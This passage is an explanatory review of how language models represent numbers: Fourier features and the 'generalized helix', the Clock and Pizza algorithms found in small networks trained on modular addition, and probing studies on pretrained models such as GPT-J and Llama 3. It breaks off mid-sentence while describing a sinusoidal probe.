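# Helical and Fourier Representations of Numbers in Language Models

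## Numbers as circles, lines and helices inside a language model

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. It has no built-in format for numbers. When it reads "27", it converts the characters into a vector, a list of several thousand values, and it processes the number through arithmetic on such vectors. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to recover the algorithms inside trained networks, therefore study how these vectors are positioned relative to one another. In several models, each integer appears to have a position along a line and on a few circles, which the integers go around once every 2, 5, 10 or 100 steps. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, call this shape a generalized helix.

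### From digits to vectors

A tokenizer first splits text into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. The model has a learned starting vector for each token, called the token embedding. Most vocabularies come from byte pair encoding. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) describes this method as starting from single characters and repeatedly merging the pair that occurs together most often in a body of text into a new token, until the vocabulary reaches its planned size. The results for numbers are haphazard. In GPT-3's vocabulary, for example, a number like 710 may have its own token while 711 has none.

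Later tokenizers split numbers according to fixed rules. Llama 3, a family of open models from Meta, has one token for each integer from 0 to 999, so "347", an example from *Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025), is a single token. Google's Gemma 2 has a tokenizer with "split digits" (Gemma Team, *Gemma 2*, 2024), which makes 347 three tokens. Going from 99 to 100 leaves Llama 3 at one token but takes Gemma from two to three, according to the token counts in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026). Both conventions are still in use. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) groups the Qwen models with the single-digit tokenizers and OpenAI's recent open models with the three-digit ones, and *A Graph Signal Processing Perspective on Numerical Sequence Representations* (2026) notes that Gemma 4 still gives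 every digit its own token.

How a number is split into tokens affects a model's arithmetic. GPT-3.5 breaks long numbers into chunks of three digits from the left, so 8302080 becomes 830, 208 and 0. With this split, it correctly answered 75.6% of Singh and Strouse's addition problems, which used numbers of seven to nine digits. Accuracy rose to 97.8% when the numbers had commas in the usual places, which force the chunks to line up from the right. Other separators worked about as well, which suggests that the improvement came from the alignment of the chunks rather than the familiarity of commas.

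Tokenization affects whether a number has a single vector whose position can be studied. Llama 3 has one vector for 347 from the start, while Gemma 2 has to assemble 347 from three positions. Researchers who study digit-by-digit models usually take the vector at the last digit, because a language model reads from left to right and only the last position has access to all the digits. Levy and Geva (2024) do this for Mistral 7B in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*. Much of the literature avoids the problem by using only single-token numbers. For example, Kantamneni and Tegmark used sums of integers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J (which has single tokens up to 361), Pythia-6.9B (up to 557) and Llama 3.1 8B.

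All of these models are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector per token position and passes it through a stack of layers. Every layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it:

h(layer l) = h(layer l−1) + attention output + MLP output

The running total h is the residual stream. In GPT-J it has 4,096 coordinates and passes through 28 layers. Two kinds of component add to it, attention heads and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons). An attention head, of which GPT-J has 16 per layer, assigns weights to the current and earlier positions and adds a weighted mixture of their information to the current position. An MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of values, one per neuron (16,384 in a GPT-J layer), applies a non-linear function to each value and maps the list back to the size of the residual stream. Llama 3.1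 uses a gated variant, which computes two such lists and multiplies them entry by entry before mapping the result back.

Given the prompt "27 + 35 =", the model predicts the next token from the vector at the equals sign. Attention heads must therefore carry information about 27 and 35 to that position. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector there into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. If the model adds correctly, the token "62" has the highest probability.

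### Fourier features and the spectrum

A Fourier feature of period T is the pair of coordinates cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), which places the integer a on a circle. The circle works like a clock face with T marks. The hand starts at 0 and moves 360/T degrees for each step of one, so it returns to 0 after T steps. The feature's frequency is 1/T, the fraction of a turn per integer. With T = 10, the numbers 7, 17, 27 and 347 all share one point.

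A feature with a short period (a high frequency) determines a number's remainder, such as whether it is odd or even or what its last digit is, but not its size. A feature with a long period gives the rough size but barely separates neighbouring numbers. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) call these two roles "classification" and "approximation" and describe addition in language models as a combination of them.

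To look for such features in a real model, one lines up the vectors of the integers 0, 1, 2 and so on as the rows of a table. Any one column is then a series of values along the number axis, and the discrete Fourier transform rewrites that series as a sum of waves. In the notation of Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, with e(n) for the vector of the integer n and N for the number of integers,

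F(ν) = (1/√N) · Σ e(n) · exp(−2πiνn), with the sum over n = 0, …, N−1.

The frequency ν takes the values 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on. F(ν) is a vector with one entry per column, and the power at each frequency is the sum of the squared magnitudes of those entries. The spectrum is a plot of power against frequency. A Fourier spike at period T is a peak at ν = 1/T that stands out from the power at neighboring frequencies.

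Llama 3 has a single token for each integer from 0 to 999. Over this range, a wave with a period of 10 has a frequency of 0.1 and completes 100 cycles. A spike at this frequency means that some part of the integers' vectors repeats every ten integers, so numbers ending in 7 share, on average, something that numbers ending in 2 lack.

A single pattern can produce spikes at several periods. Any pattern that depends only on the last digit is a sum of waves with periods 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2, the harmonics of ten. If a model stored the last digit as ten unrelated vectors, all equally far apart and not arranged in a circle, its spectrum would still have equally high peaks at all five periods. Uneven power, concentrated at some harmonics, suggests a circle. Zhou and colleagues found the largest short-period components of GPT-2-XL's number embeddings at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, with no comparable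 peak at 3.33.

A spike also reflects only the group averages. Fu and colleagues prove that the average vectors for the ten last digits can lie far apart while the individual numbers scatter so widely around them that no linear classifier can distinguish the groups. A spike is therefore necessary but not sufficient for reading off the last digit with a linear classifier.

### The generalized helix

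Subhash Kantamneni remarks in a blog post on the helix work that it is hard to see how a model could decide which of two numbers is greater using only periodic features, such as circles. He and Tegmark therefore also looked for a line. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, to GPT-J's residual stream after its first layer. For the integers 0 to 99, the position along that direction grew roughly in proportion to the number. When they included numbers up to 360, there was a sharp break at 100, so GPT-J seems to treat three-digit numbers differently, and a single straight line is a fair description only below 100.

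Their formula puts the line and the circles together:

h(a) = C·B(a)

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

Here h(a) is the vector in the residual stream at the token for a, and B(a) is a list of nine values computed from a alone. C is a matrix whose nine columns are directions in the residual stream. Multiplying C by B(a) scales each direction by the corresponding value and adds the results. Only C depends on the particular model. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted it by regression, then tested it by putting the fitted vectors back into the running model. With a single period, the formula describes an ordinary helix, like the handrail of a spiral staircase. With four periods, it combines four circles with one shared line.

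For a = 27 the entries come out as follows.

| Period T | Turns (27/T) | Angle after whole turns | (cos, sin) | What the angle fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.5 | 180° | (−1, 0) | odd |
| 5 | 5.4 | 144° | (−0.809, 0.588) | remainder 2 on division by 5 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 252° | (−0.309, −0.951) | last digit 7 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 97.2° | (−0.125, 0.992) | last two digits 27 |

So B(27) is the list 27, −1, 0, −0.809, 0.588, −0.309, −0.951, −0.125, 0.992.

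The period-2 row describes two points on a line rather than a circle. The sine of πa is zero for every integer a, so the third entry of B(a) never changes, while the cosine is +1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones. Only eight of the formula's nine entries therefore vary, and the data cannot determine the column of C that corresponds to the period-2 sine.

Much of this information is also redundant. Between 0 and 99, the period-100 angle already identifies the number, and the last digit already determines the remainder on division by 5 and by 2. The redundancy probably improves precision. On a circle of period 100, neighbouring integers are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a little noise would confuse 27 with 28. They are 36 degrees apart on the circle of period 10, 72 degrees apart on the circle of period 5, and at opposite ends of the parity axis. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J's circles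 grow larger with the period, which partly offsets the crowding. Angles are also convenient for addition, because adding the angles of two numbers gives the angle of their sum. Researchers call the method based on this idea the Clock algorithm. On the period-10 circle, 27 is at 252 degrees and 35 is at 180. These add to 432 degrees, which is equivalent to 72, the position of 2, and the sum of 27 and 35 is 62, which ends in 2.

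The evidence for a period of 100 is weaker than for 2, 5 and 10, which appear as clear peaks in GPT-J's spectrum. Kantamneni and Tegmark write that they were cautious about long periods and chose 100 partly for its large magnitude and partly because people write numbers in base ten. Their transform also ran over 360 integers. Because 360 is divisible by 2, 5 and 10 but not by 100, the first three periods fall exactly on the frequency grid, while the nearest ones to 100 are 90 and 120. Later work on Llama 3.1 8B supports 100 but adds other periods. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) trained linear readouts for every period from 1 to 150 on the model's vectors for sums, and could reliably recover 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The formula's four periods are therefore best read as a compact description that may not cover everything a model stores.

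### A line, a set of digits, or several circles

A language model might represent numbers in simpler ways than a helix. It might store a number as a point on a line, or store each digit separately. Levy and Geva argue for a version of the digit representation in which each digit has its own circle with ten positions. The model might also place the whole number on several circles with different periods.

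These pictures differ in which numbers are neighbours. The distances below assume one ten-step circle for each of the two digits, and four circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 in the last column. Every circle has radius 1, and the distances exclude the helix's line.

| Pair | Point on a line | A circle for each digit | Circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 and 28 | 1 | 0.62 | 2.40 |
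| 29 and 30 | 1 | 0.87 | 2.40 |
| 27 and 37 | 10 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 27 and 77 | 50 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

On the line, 28 is the closest of these numbers to 27. With separate digits, 28 and 37 are equally close to 27, as each differs from it by one step in one digit. On the several circles, 37 is very close to 27, and even 77 is closer than 28, because 27 and 28 have different positions on every circle. Distance on the line or the several circles depends only on how far apart two numbers are, so 29 and 30 are as close as any other consecutive pair. With separate digits, 29 and 30 are farther apart than consecutive numbers that share a tens digit, because both digits change. The table shows only tendencies, because real models may have circles of different sizes, and a line as prominent as the helix formula allows would pull numbers of similar size together again.

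Arithmetic mistakes also give evidence about how a model represents numbers. Levy and Geva use the example of a sum whose correct answer is 833. If the model kept numbers on a line, small disturbances should give answers like 831 or 834. If it kept digits, one misread digit should give 823 or 633. Several circles would also allow 823, since an error on a long-period circle can leave the last digit unchanged. Errors by multiples of ten are therefore evidence against a pure line, but they do not distinguish digits from circles.

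Circles for individual digits and Fourier features of the whole number are hard to separate in general. A circle for the units digit is the same as a Fourier feature of period 10, but the two representations differ in the tens. If the model stores a tens digit, all the numbers from 90 to 99 share one point on the tens circle, and the next point belongs to 100 or, if numbers have only two digits, to 0. On a circle of period 100, the numbers from 90 to 99 spread evenly over an arc. Subhash Kantamneni reports a small check: he fitted a period-100 helix to GPT-J's vectors for numbers that do not end in 3, then projected 3, 13, 23 and so on into it, and 93 landed between 89 and 95. This favours a continuous arc, though only "roughly", in his word.

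The tokenizer also matters. A model that receives 347 as the separate tokens 3, 4 and 7 already has the digits in its input. Llama 3 receives 347 as a single token, so if it represents the individual digits internally, it must have learned to separate them. Baeumel and colleagues concentrated on models with multi-digit tokens for this reason.

### Directions, planes and sparse autoencoders

Circular representations do not fit easily with the linear representation hypothesis, which much interpretability research assumes. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) split the hypothesis into two claims. The first is that each concept a model represents corresponds to a single direction, and the distance along that direction gives the concept's strength or value. The second is that a model's internal vector is the sum of a few such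 contributions from a very large set of possible ones.

A circle fits the hypothesis in one sense. It lies in a plane, which is a two-dimensional linear subspace of the residual stream, and the model can add it to other contributions. Each of its two coordinates is also a linear readout. But the claim about single directions fails. Along the cosine axis of the period-10 circle, 23 and 27 have the same value, −0.309, and only the sine distinguishes them. A tilted axis can avoid such exact ties, but it cannot keep the digits in order, because values along any fixed direction rise and then fall over one trip round the circle. Engels and colleagues accept that their circles are linear in that a small linear subspace contains them, and non-linear in that the subspace has more than one dimension.

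Engels and colleagues count a circle as one two-dimensional feature, not two one-dimensional features, because it is not reducible. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude might be an example of the first case, and dog breeds of the second. The two coordinates of a circle are not independent, since a cosine of −0.309 leaves only two possible values for the sine, and both coordinates are nonzero at most points on the circle. Some parts of the helix do count as separate features under this definition. For numbers drawn evenly from 0 to 99, parity is independent of the remainder on division by 5, so the period-2 axis and the period-5 circle, taken by themselves, are two features. Engels and colleagues keep the second claim of the hypothesis, the sparse sum, but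 let its terms have several dimensions. A circle or helix on which the values of one concept lie is called a feature manifold.

The most common tool for finding features, however, looks for single directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that researchers train on a model's internal vectors. It takes a vector x, computes a long list of activations from it, sets the negative ones to zero, and rebuilds x as a sum of fixed directions weighted by the activations that remain. Each unit of the list is a latent, with an activation that is never negative and a decoder direction of its own, and the decoder directions together form the dictionary. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the number of active latents:

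‖x − D·ReLU(E·x)‖² + λ · (number of active latents)

E is the matrix that computes the activations, ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and the columns of D are the decoder directions. The weight λ sets how strongly training favours few active latents over an exact copy of x (in practice, a smoother penalty replaces the count). The dictionary usually has many more directions than x has coordinates, so a concept with one direction can have its own latent. A single latent can't represent a circle, because it can only add larger or smaller amounts of one fixed direction. The dictionary can instead cover the circle with many latents that are each active on a short stretch of it, which is called tiling.

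## Small networks trained on modular addition

Researchers first found addition by rotation in small networks trained only on modular addition. In this task, the answer to a + b is the remainder when the sum is divided by a fixed number p, the modulus. With p = 12, this is clock arithmetic, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. With p = 113, there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, so a researcher can run the network on all of them. The network is also small enough to inspect every weight. Each number is an arbitrary symbol with its own learned vector, not a string of digits, and the answer is one of p unordered labels, so the format of the data doesn't suggest that the numbers lie on a circle.

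### Circles and generalization

Networks trained on this task often show "grokking". They learn to answer the training questions perfectly but fail on all others for thousands more steps, then become accurate on those too. In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) plotted the number vectors of a small transformer along their two main directions of variation at several stages of training. The numbers formed a circle at about the time the network began to generalize.

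To explain why an orderly arrangement helps, Liu and colleagues studied a simpler model that adds the vectors of a and b and passes the sum to an MLP. Suppose the vectors for 5 and 9 have the same sum as those for 6 and 8. The MLP then receives the same input for both questions, so if it has learned 6 + 8 from the training data, it also gets 5 + 9 right. For ordinary addition of small numbers, if the vectors are evenly spaced along a line, all pairs with the same total have the same vector sum. The researchers predicted the model's accuracy from the positions of its vectors alone, and the predictions closely matched the measured accuracy.

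The sums match less closely on a circle, where the summed vectors of two pairs with the same answer lie on one line through the center but at different distances from it. Liu and colleagues note that the MLP therefore has to treat a whole "pizza slice" of the plane as one answer. Their results connect the circle with generalization but don't explain how a full transformer computes with it.

### The Clock algorithm

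In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons computes modular addition. They used the modulus p = 113 and trained the network on 30% of the questions. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, the network answered nearly all the others correctly.

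The method they recovered is the Clock algorithm. The network stores the cosines and sines of the angles wa and wb, where w is the angle between consecutive numbers. It then computes the cosine and sine of the summed angle from products of these values:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

Finally, it gives every candidate answer c the score

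cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct remainder. The network doesn't need to multiply inputs again in the last step, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants for each candidate c and can be stored as weights.

To compute 7 + 8 with p = 10 and w = 36 degrees, we start with 7 at 252 degrees and 8 at 288. Their cosines are −0.309 and 0.309, and both sines are −0.951. The first identity gives −0.095 − 0.905 = −1, and the second gives 0.294 − 0.294 = 0. The point (−1, 0) is at 180 degrees, which is 252 + 288 = 540 minus a full turn of 360. The number 5 is also at 180 degrees, so candidate 5 scores 1, its neighbours 4 and 6 score 0.81, and 0, on the opposite side, scores −1.

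A linear layer cannot carry out the middle step. It can only add something computed from a to something computed from b, so changing a from 0 to 5 must change its output by the same amount whatever b is. But that change makes cos(36°·(a+b)) fall from 1 to −1 when b is 0 and rise from −1 to 1 when b is 5. The two inputs have to interact, which the identities achieve by multiplying terms computed from a by terms computed from b.

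Attention can compute such a product. At the equals sign, each head divides its attention between a and b. In this network, the share going to a was close to 0.5 plus a wave in a minus the same wave in b. The head multiplies the vectors it collects by these shares, so a wave in b multiplies a wave in a. Nanda and colleagues found two heads that did this, each at a different frequency. The other two heads had nearly opposite attention patterns and passed on the same content, so their products cancelled and they mainly amplified the number vectors. The network used five frequencies, so the products for the other three presumably arose in the MLP. The analysis did not explain how the MLP's neurons formed them.

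### Why one circle is not enough

The 113 numbers must fit evenly around a circle, so w has to be a whole multiple k of 360/113 degrees. Counting from 0 to 113 then goes around the circle k times. Nanda and colleagues found that their network relied on k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which correspond to periods between about 2.2 and 8.1.

On any one of these circles, the best wrong answer scores almost as high as the right one. With k = 14, for example, each step is 14/113 of a turn, so eight steps make 112/113 of a turn, and a candidate eight too high scores 0.998. A different k puts different numbers next to each other. The table gives the scores of candidates at several distances from the correct answer, and each candidate's total if all five circles count equally.

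| Distance from correct answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 8 | 0.998 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 16 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

The waves all peak together only at the correct answer. For this set of frequencies, the highest-scoring wrong answer is sixteen steps away and gets about half the correct answer's score. Once the network scales up its logits, the softmax turns this gap into a high probability for the correct answer.

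### Checking the account

Nanda and colleagues tested the account at every stage of the network. They approximated the matrix from MLP neurons to logits using ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of five frequencies, with an error below 0.55% of the matrix's size. Along each direction, the cosine or sine of w(a+b) explained 93% to 98% of the variance in the neurons' output.

They also removed parts of the computation. Deleting any of the five frequencies from the logits greatly increased the loss, the error that training minimises, while deleting everything except those five frequencies reduced it by 70%. When they removed the ten directions from the MLP's output, the network did worse than uniform guessing. Four more networks, trained from other random starting weights, used the same method with different sets of three or four frequencies. For a network of this size, the evidence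 covers almost the whole path from input to answer.

The analysis also showed that the sudden improvement in grokking follows a period of gradual learning. Nanda and colleagues tracked the network's performance using only its five final frequencies, and how much worse it did on the training questions without them. The network had memorized the training data by about pass 1,400. The Clock then developed gradually until about pass 9,400, while accuracy on new questions stayed low. That accuracy jumped only afterwards, as weight decay, a training penalty that pulls all weights towards zero, removed the memorized answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, describes grokking as the controlled setting in which researchers have demonstrated this kind of measurement most completely.

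### The Pizza algorithm

A network can arrange its number vectors in a circle without using the Clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained a transformer on addition modulo 59 with its attention weights fixed at a constant, so that attention could not multiply anything. The network still learned circles and solved the task, using a method the researchers called the Pizza algorithm.

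The Pizza algorithm averages the two vectors, which puts the result inside the circle. With p = 10 again, the average of 7 and 8 lies at 270 degrees and 0.951 from the center. The average of 2 and 3, which also sum to 5 modulo 10, lies at the same distance but at 90 degrees. All pairs with the answer 5 fall on the line through these two points and the center, so the answer corresponds to two opposite slices of the pizza.

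To turn the slice into an answer, the network has to double the angle, which maps both 90 and 270 degrees to 180, the position of 5. It can do this with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value. The inputs still interact, but through a non-linear function of their sum rather than explicit multiplication.

The method has a weakness for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The average of 2 and 7 is the center, and so is the average of 3 and 8, although the answers are 9 and 1. An odd modulus has no exact opposites, but near-opposites still land close to the center, where the slices are narrow. The scores of the two algorithms show the difference:

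Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor shrinks as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle. Zhong and colleagues used this to distinguish the algorithms. Their "distance irrelevance" divides the spread of the correct answers' logits among pairs with the same a − b by the spread among all pairs, so a low value suggests the Pizza algorithm. They also measured "gradient symmetricity", which is how similarly a logit responds to small changes in a's vector and b's vector. The two responses are the same if the network averages the vectors first, but generally differ if it multiplies them.

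| Measurement | Constant attention (Pizza) | Ordinary attention (Clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Accuracy with only the three main circles | 91.4% | 100% |

With the constant-attention network's number vectors reduced to a single circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits and the Clock formula about 75%. The network's accuracy fell to 32.8%. The errors occurred at particular values of a − b, as expected from the Pizza method's weakness when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle. When a network uses several circles, the others can compensate for this weakness in any one of them.

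Zhong and colleagues then varied the mix of constant and learned attention and found that networks switched sharply from Pizza to Clock as the share of learned attention rose. Wider networks needed a larger share before they switched. These comparisons covered only networks with nearly perfect circles. Among transformers that reached full accuracy, only 34% of those with one layer and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers met this strict criterion. In the rest, the shapes formed by the number vectors included lines and more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left largely unexplained.

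### How ReLU neurons double an angle

Zhong and colleagues ran the MLP on every input and confirmed that it doubles the angle. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues later explained how its neurons do this in networks with constant attention and p = 59, in *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024).

Each neuron responds mainly to one frequency and has its own phase φ, an offset that shifts its wave. Apart from a factor common to all neurons of that frequency, its activation is ReLU(cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)). Its weight for candidate c follows cos(wc + 2φ), with exactly twice the phase. The ReLU cuts off the negative half of the wave, and a wave cut in this way contains a component at twice the original frequency. If the phases are spread evenly around the circle, the doubled component adds up across neurons and the others cancel. With infinitely many neurons the sum becomes an integral:

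∫ ReLU(cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(w(a+b−c)), with φ running from −π to π.

A real network has finitely many neurons, and each acts roughly like one rectangle in an approximation of the area under a curve. For the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the approximation error was 3% to 5%. They also proved upper bounds on the error from the weights alone, without trying all the inputs, but these were much looser, at 48% to 70%. They repeated the analysis on 151 networks, and in 100 of them, each neuron's main input frequency matched its main output frequency. In 82% of the frequency groups in those 100 networks, all the measured errors were below 10%.

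This work also made the distinction between Clock and Pizza less sharp. The Clock formula fitted the main network's full logits better than the Pizza formula did, with an R² (share of variance explained) of 0.98 against 0.86, even though the network averaged its inputs. It fitted better because each neuron also had a weaker wave at twice its main frequency. For the correct answer, this wave adds a positive amount when a and b are nearly opposite, which is where Pizza is weak. Zhong and colleagues had noticed circles with this doubled frequency but judged them unimportant because those circles alone gave only 16.7% accuracy. They had found that Pizza fitted better in networks with a single circle left, which lacked the correction from the doubled frequency.

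A good fit to the Clock formula is therefore weak evidence that a network uses the Clock. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) confirms this with artificial logits for p = 31, where the Clock and Pizza formulas each explained 81% of the variance in logits generated from the other. The study's networks had a distance irrelevance of at least 0.976, and adding the Pizza formula to the Clock formula barely improved the fit. Together, these two results are stronger evidence for the Clock than either formula's fit alone.

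### One algorithm or two

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the Clock and Pizza algorithms are versions of one algorithm. They compared plain MLPs with transformers of both designs. In all three, most first-layer neurons added a wave in *a* to a wave in *b* of the same frequency. They relate this to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders on division by smaller numbers. For example, 7 + 8 is odd and divisible by 5, and 5 is the only number from 0 to 9 that is both, so the answer with *p* = 10 is 5.

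A prime modulus such as 113 has no smaller factors to use. McCracken and colleagues argue that the network uses approximate groups instead. A neuron is active when the answer lies on a certain stretch of its circle. Circles of different frequencies order the numbers differently, so only the correct answer fits all of them well. McCracken and colleagues prove that if the frequencies are random, the number needed to separate the correct answer clearly from the others grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. The counts in their trained networks followed that pattern, except that networks with a single hidden layer and no learned number vectors used about p/2 frequencies for modulus p. The study does not explain why adding number vectors or layers reduces the count.

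Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and reject the original distinction. They grouped all neurons of the same frequency, compared the shapes of the resulting representations across hundreds of circuits, and concluded that constant and learned attention lead to the same algorithm. The two studies share their lead authors, so they are not independent confirmation. Whether there are one or two algorithms also depends on the level of description. All these networks combine evidence from several circles, but two of them do so in ways that really differ in their dependence on a − b, as Zhong and colleagues measured.

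Theory now also covers why such networks work and how training produces them. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a two-layer ReLU network with cosine weights and random phases gives the correct remainder with probability approaching 1 as the network widens. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, found the doubled phases again in trained two-layer networks. They describe the combination of neurons as a majority vote in which evenly spread phases cancel the noise of individual neurons.

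*Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) described the emergence of the frequencies as still an open problem. According to He and colleagues, every neuron starts with a random mixture of frequencies, which compete during training. The frequency with the greatest initial strength and the best-aligned input and output phases grows fastest and displaces the rest. This would explain why networks that differ only in their random starting weights end up with different frequencies. The proofs concern simplified two-layer networks, so they apply to full transformers only by analogy.

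### From remainders to ordinary sums

These results don't establish that a language model adds in the same way. Nanda and colleagues caution that their analysis took much manual work on a small network with one task, and that larger models contain many more circuits. Modular addition also suits circular representations, because in arithmetic modulo 113 the number after 112 is 0. Ordinary integers don't wrap around, and when Liu and colleagues trained their simple model on ordinary addition, its number vectors formed a line.

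The frequencies also differ. In the small transformers they vary with the starting weights, whereas the periods reported for language models, such as 2, 5 and 10, follow the decimal system. The networks that McCracken and colleagues trained with a modulus of 66 are a partial parallel, because they favoured frequencies that divide the modulus.

With the circles in Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix, the Clock algorithm would also give a language model only the last two digits of an ordinary sum. The circles' periods all divide 100, so 98 and 198 have the same position on every circle. A model that added 99 and 99 using only these circles could not tell whether the answer was 98 or 198. It would need the helix's linear component, or some other estimate of size, to decide.

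## What spectra, probes and error patterns show in pretrained models

A pretrained language model learns its number vectors from ordinary text, not from a table of sums with a fixed modulus. Researchers have looked for circles in these vectors without changing the model, by computing spectra, training probes (small classifiers or regressions that predict a property of a number from its vector), and studying the model's wrong answers.

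### The same peaks in many models

Zhou and colleagues found peaks at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 in a copy of GPT-2-XL that they had fine-tuned on addition. The embeddings of other pretrained models had similar peaks, which suggests that fine-tuning did not create them. The researchers also sorted GPT-2's number embeddings into ten clusters, which grouped numbers by size and by whether they were multiples of 10.

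For GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark used the residual stream after the first layer, because earlier work had found that this layer matters for processing numbers. Besides the peaks at 2, 5 and 10, they found that distances between the representations of pairs of numbers rose and fell periodically, as expected if the numbers lie on circles. The first principal component, which was roughly linear below 100, suggested a line. So did the distance from a single-digit number to the numbers just above it, which grew in proportion to the numerical difference.

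*Unravelling the Mechanisms of Manipulating Numbers in Language Models* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) compared the embeddings of eight models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families. The 63 strongest frequencies were the same in all eight. The researchers also measured the similarity between every pair of numbers within each model and correlated these similarities between models. For every pair of models, the correlation was higher for numbers than for 1,000 random tokens. The vectors themselves may still differ, because two models can have the same pairwise similarities while their vectors point in different directions.

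Fu and colleagues found peaks at 2, 5 and 10 in a much wider range of systems, including DeepSeek-V3, several language models that are not transformers, and GloVe and FastText, two older methods that give each word a single fixed vector. They also found the peaks in counts of how often each number occurs in text, presumably because people write round numbers more often than others. These counts involve no arithmetic, so the peaks alone are not evidence that a model has learned arithmetic.

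### Probes for single digits

A probe tests whether a property can be read from the vector of an individual number. Levy and Geva used a matrix P with two rows, which maps a vector h to a point in a plane. For each digit position they chose P to minimize

‖P·h − (cos(2πd/10), sin(2πd/10))‖²

over the training numbers, where d is the digit in that position. The angle of the resulting point then gives the predicted digit. Levy and Geva took the numbers up to 2,000, trained on 1,800 of them and tested on the other 200.

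The probes, averaged over all but the earliest layers, recovered every digit of 91% of the test numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. The results were similar even though Mistral receives each digit as a separate token and Llama receives up to three digits per token. When Levy and Geva repeated the procedure in other bases, accuracy was usually no higher than 20%, although base 5 did better. Reading the whole number from one circle with 2,000 steps worked less than 1% of the time. They concluded that the models represent numbers digit by digit, but that other representations may also exist.

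The contrast between digits and whole values is weaker evidence for separate digits than it looks, because a probe could read tens digits correctly from a model that doesn't store them. Suppose a model has only a circle of period 100, on which neighbouring numbers are 3.6 degrees apart. The numbers 20 to 29 then lie on an arc from 72 to 104.4 degrees. The best-fitting probe rotates this arc back by 16.2 degrees, so it runs from 55.8 to 88.2. The probe matches each number to the nearest of ten digit marks, which are 36 degrees apart, with the mark for 2 at 72 degrees. It would therefore read the tens digit of every number on the arc as 2, with a margin of 1.8 degrees at each end. The same holds for the other tens digits.

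A circle with 2,000 steps requires far more precision. Its numbers are 0.18 degrees apart, so an error of 0.1 degrees gives the wrong number. This probe's failure means no single circle of that length is precise enough to identify a number. Several less precise circles could still identify it together, as they do in the small networks trained on modular addition.

### Probes for the whole value

Zhu and colleagues had earlier looked for a number's value along a line, using linear probes to predict its logarithm. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) reports that these probes' predictions correlated with the true values but were seldom exactly right. Both can be true of the same probe. If its predictions for the numbers 0 to 999 have a typical error of 10, their correlation with the true values is above 0.999,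 but only about 4% of them round to the right integer.

Kadlčík and colleagues designed a probe that uses many frequencies at once. They worked with the input embeddings of models that have one token for each integer from 0 to 999. Such a model has only one embedding for 42, so a probe cannot learn from some examples of 42 and be tested on others. It has to recognise numbers that were missing from its training data. The sinusoidal probe does this by giving every candidate integer i the score

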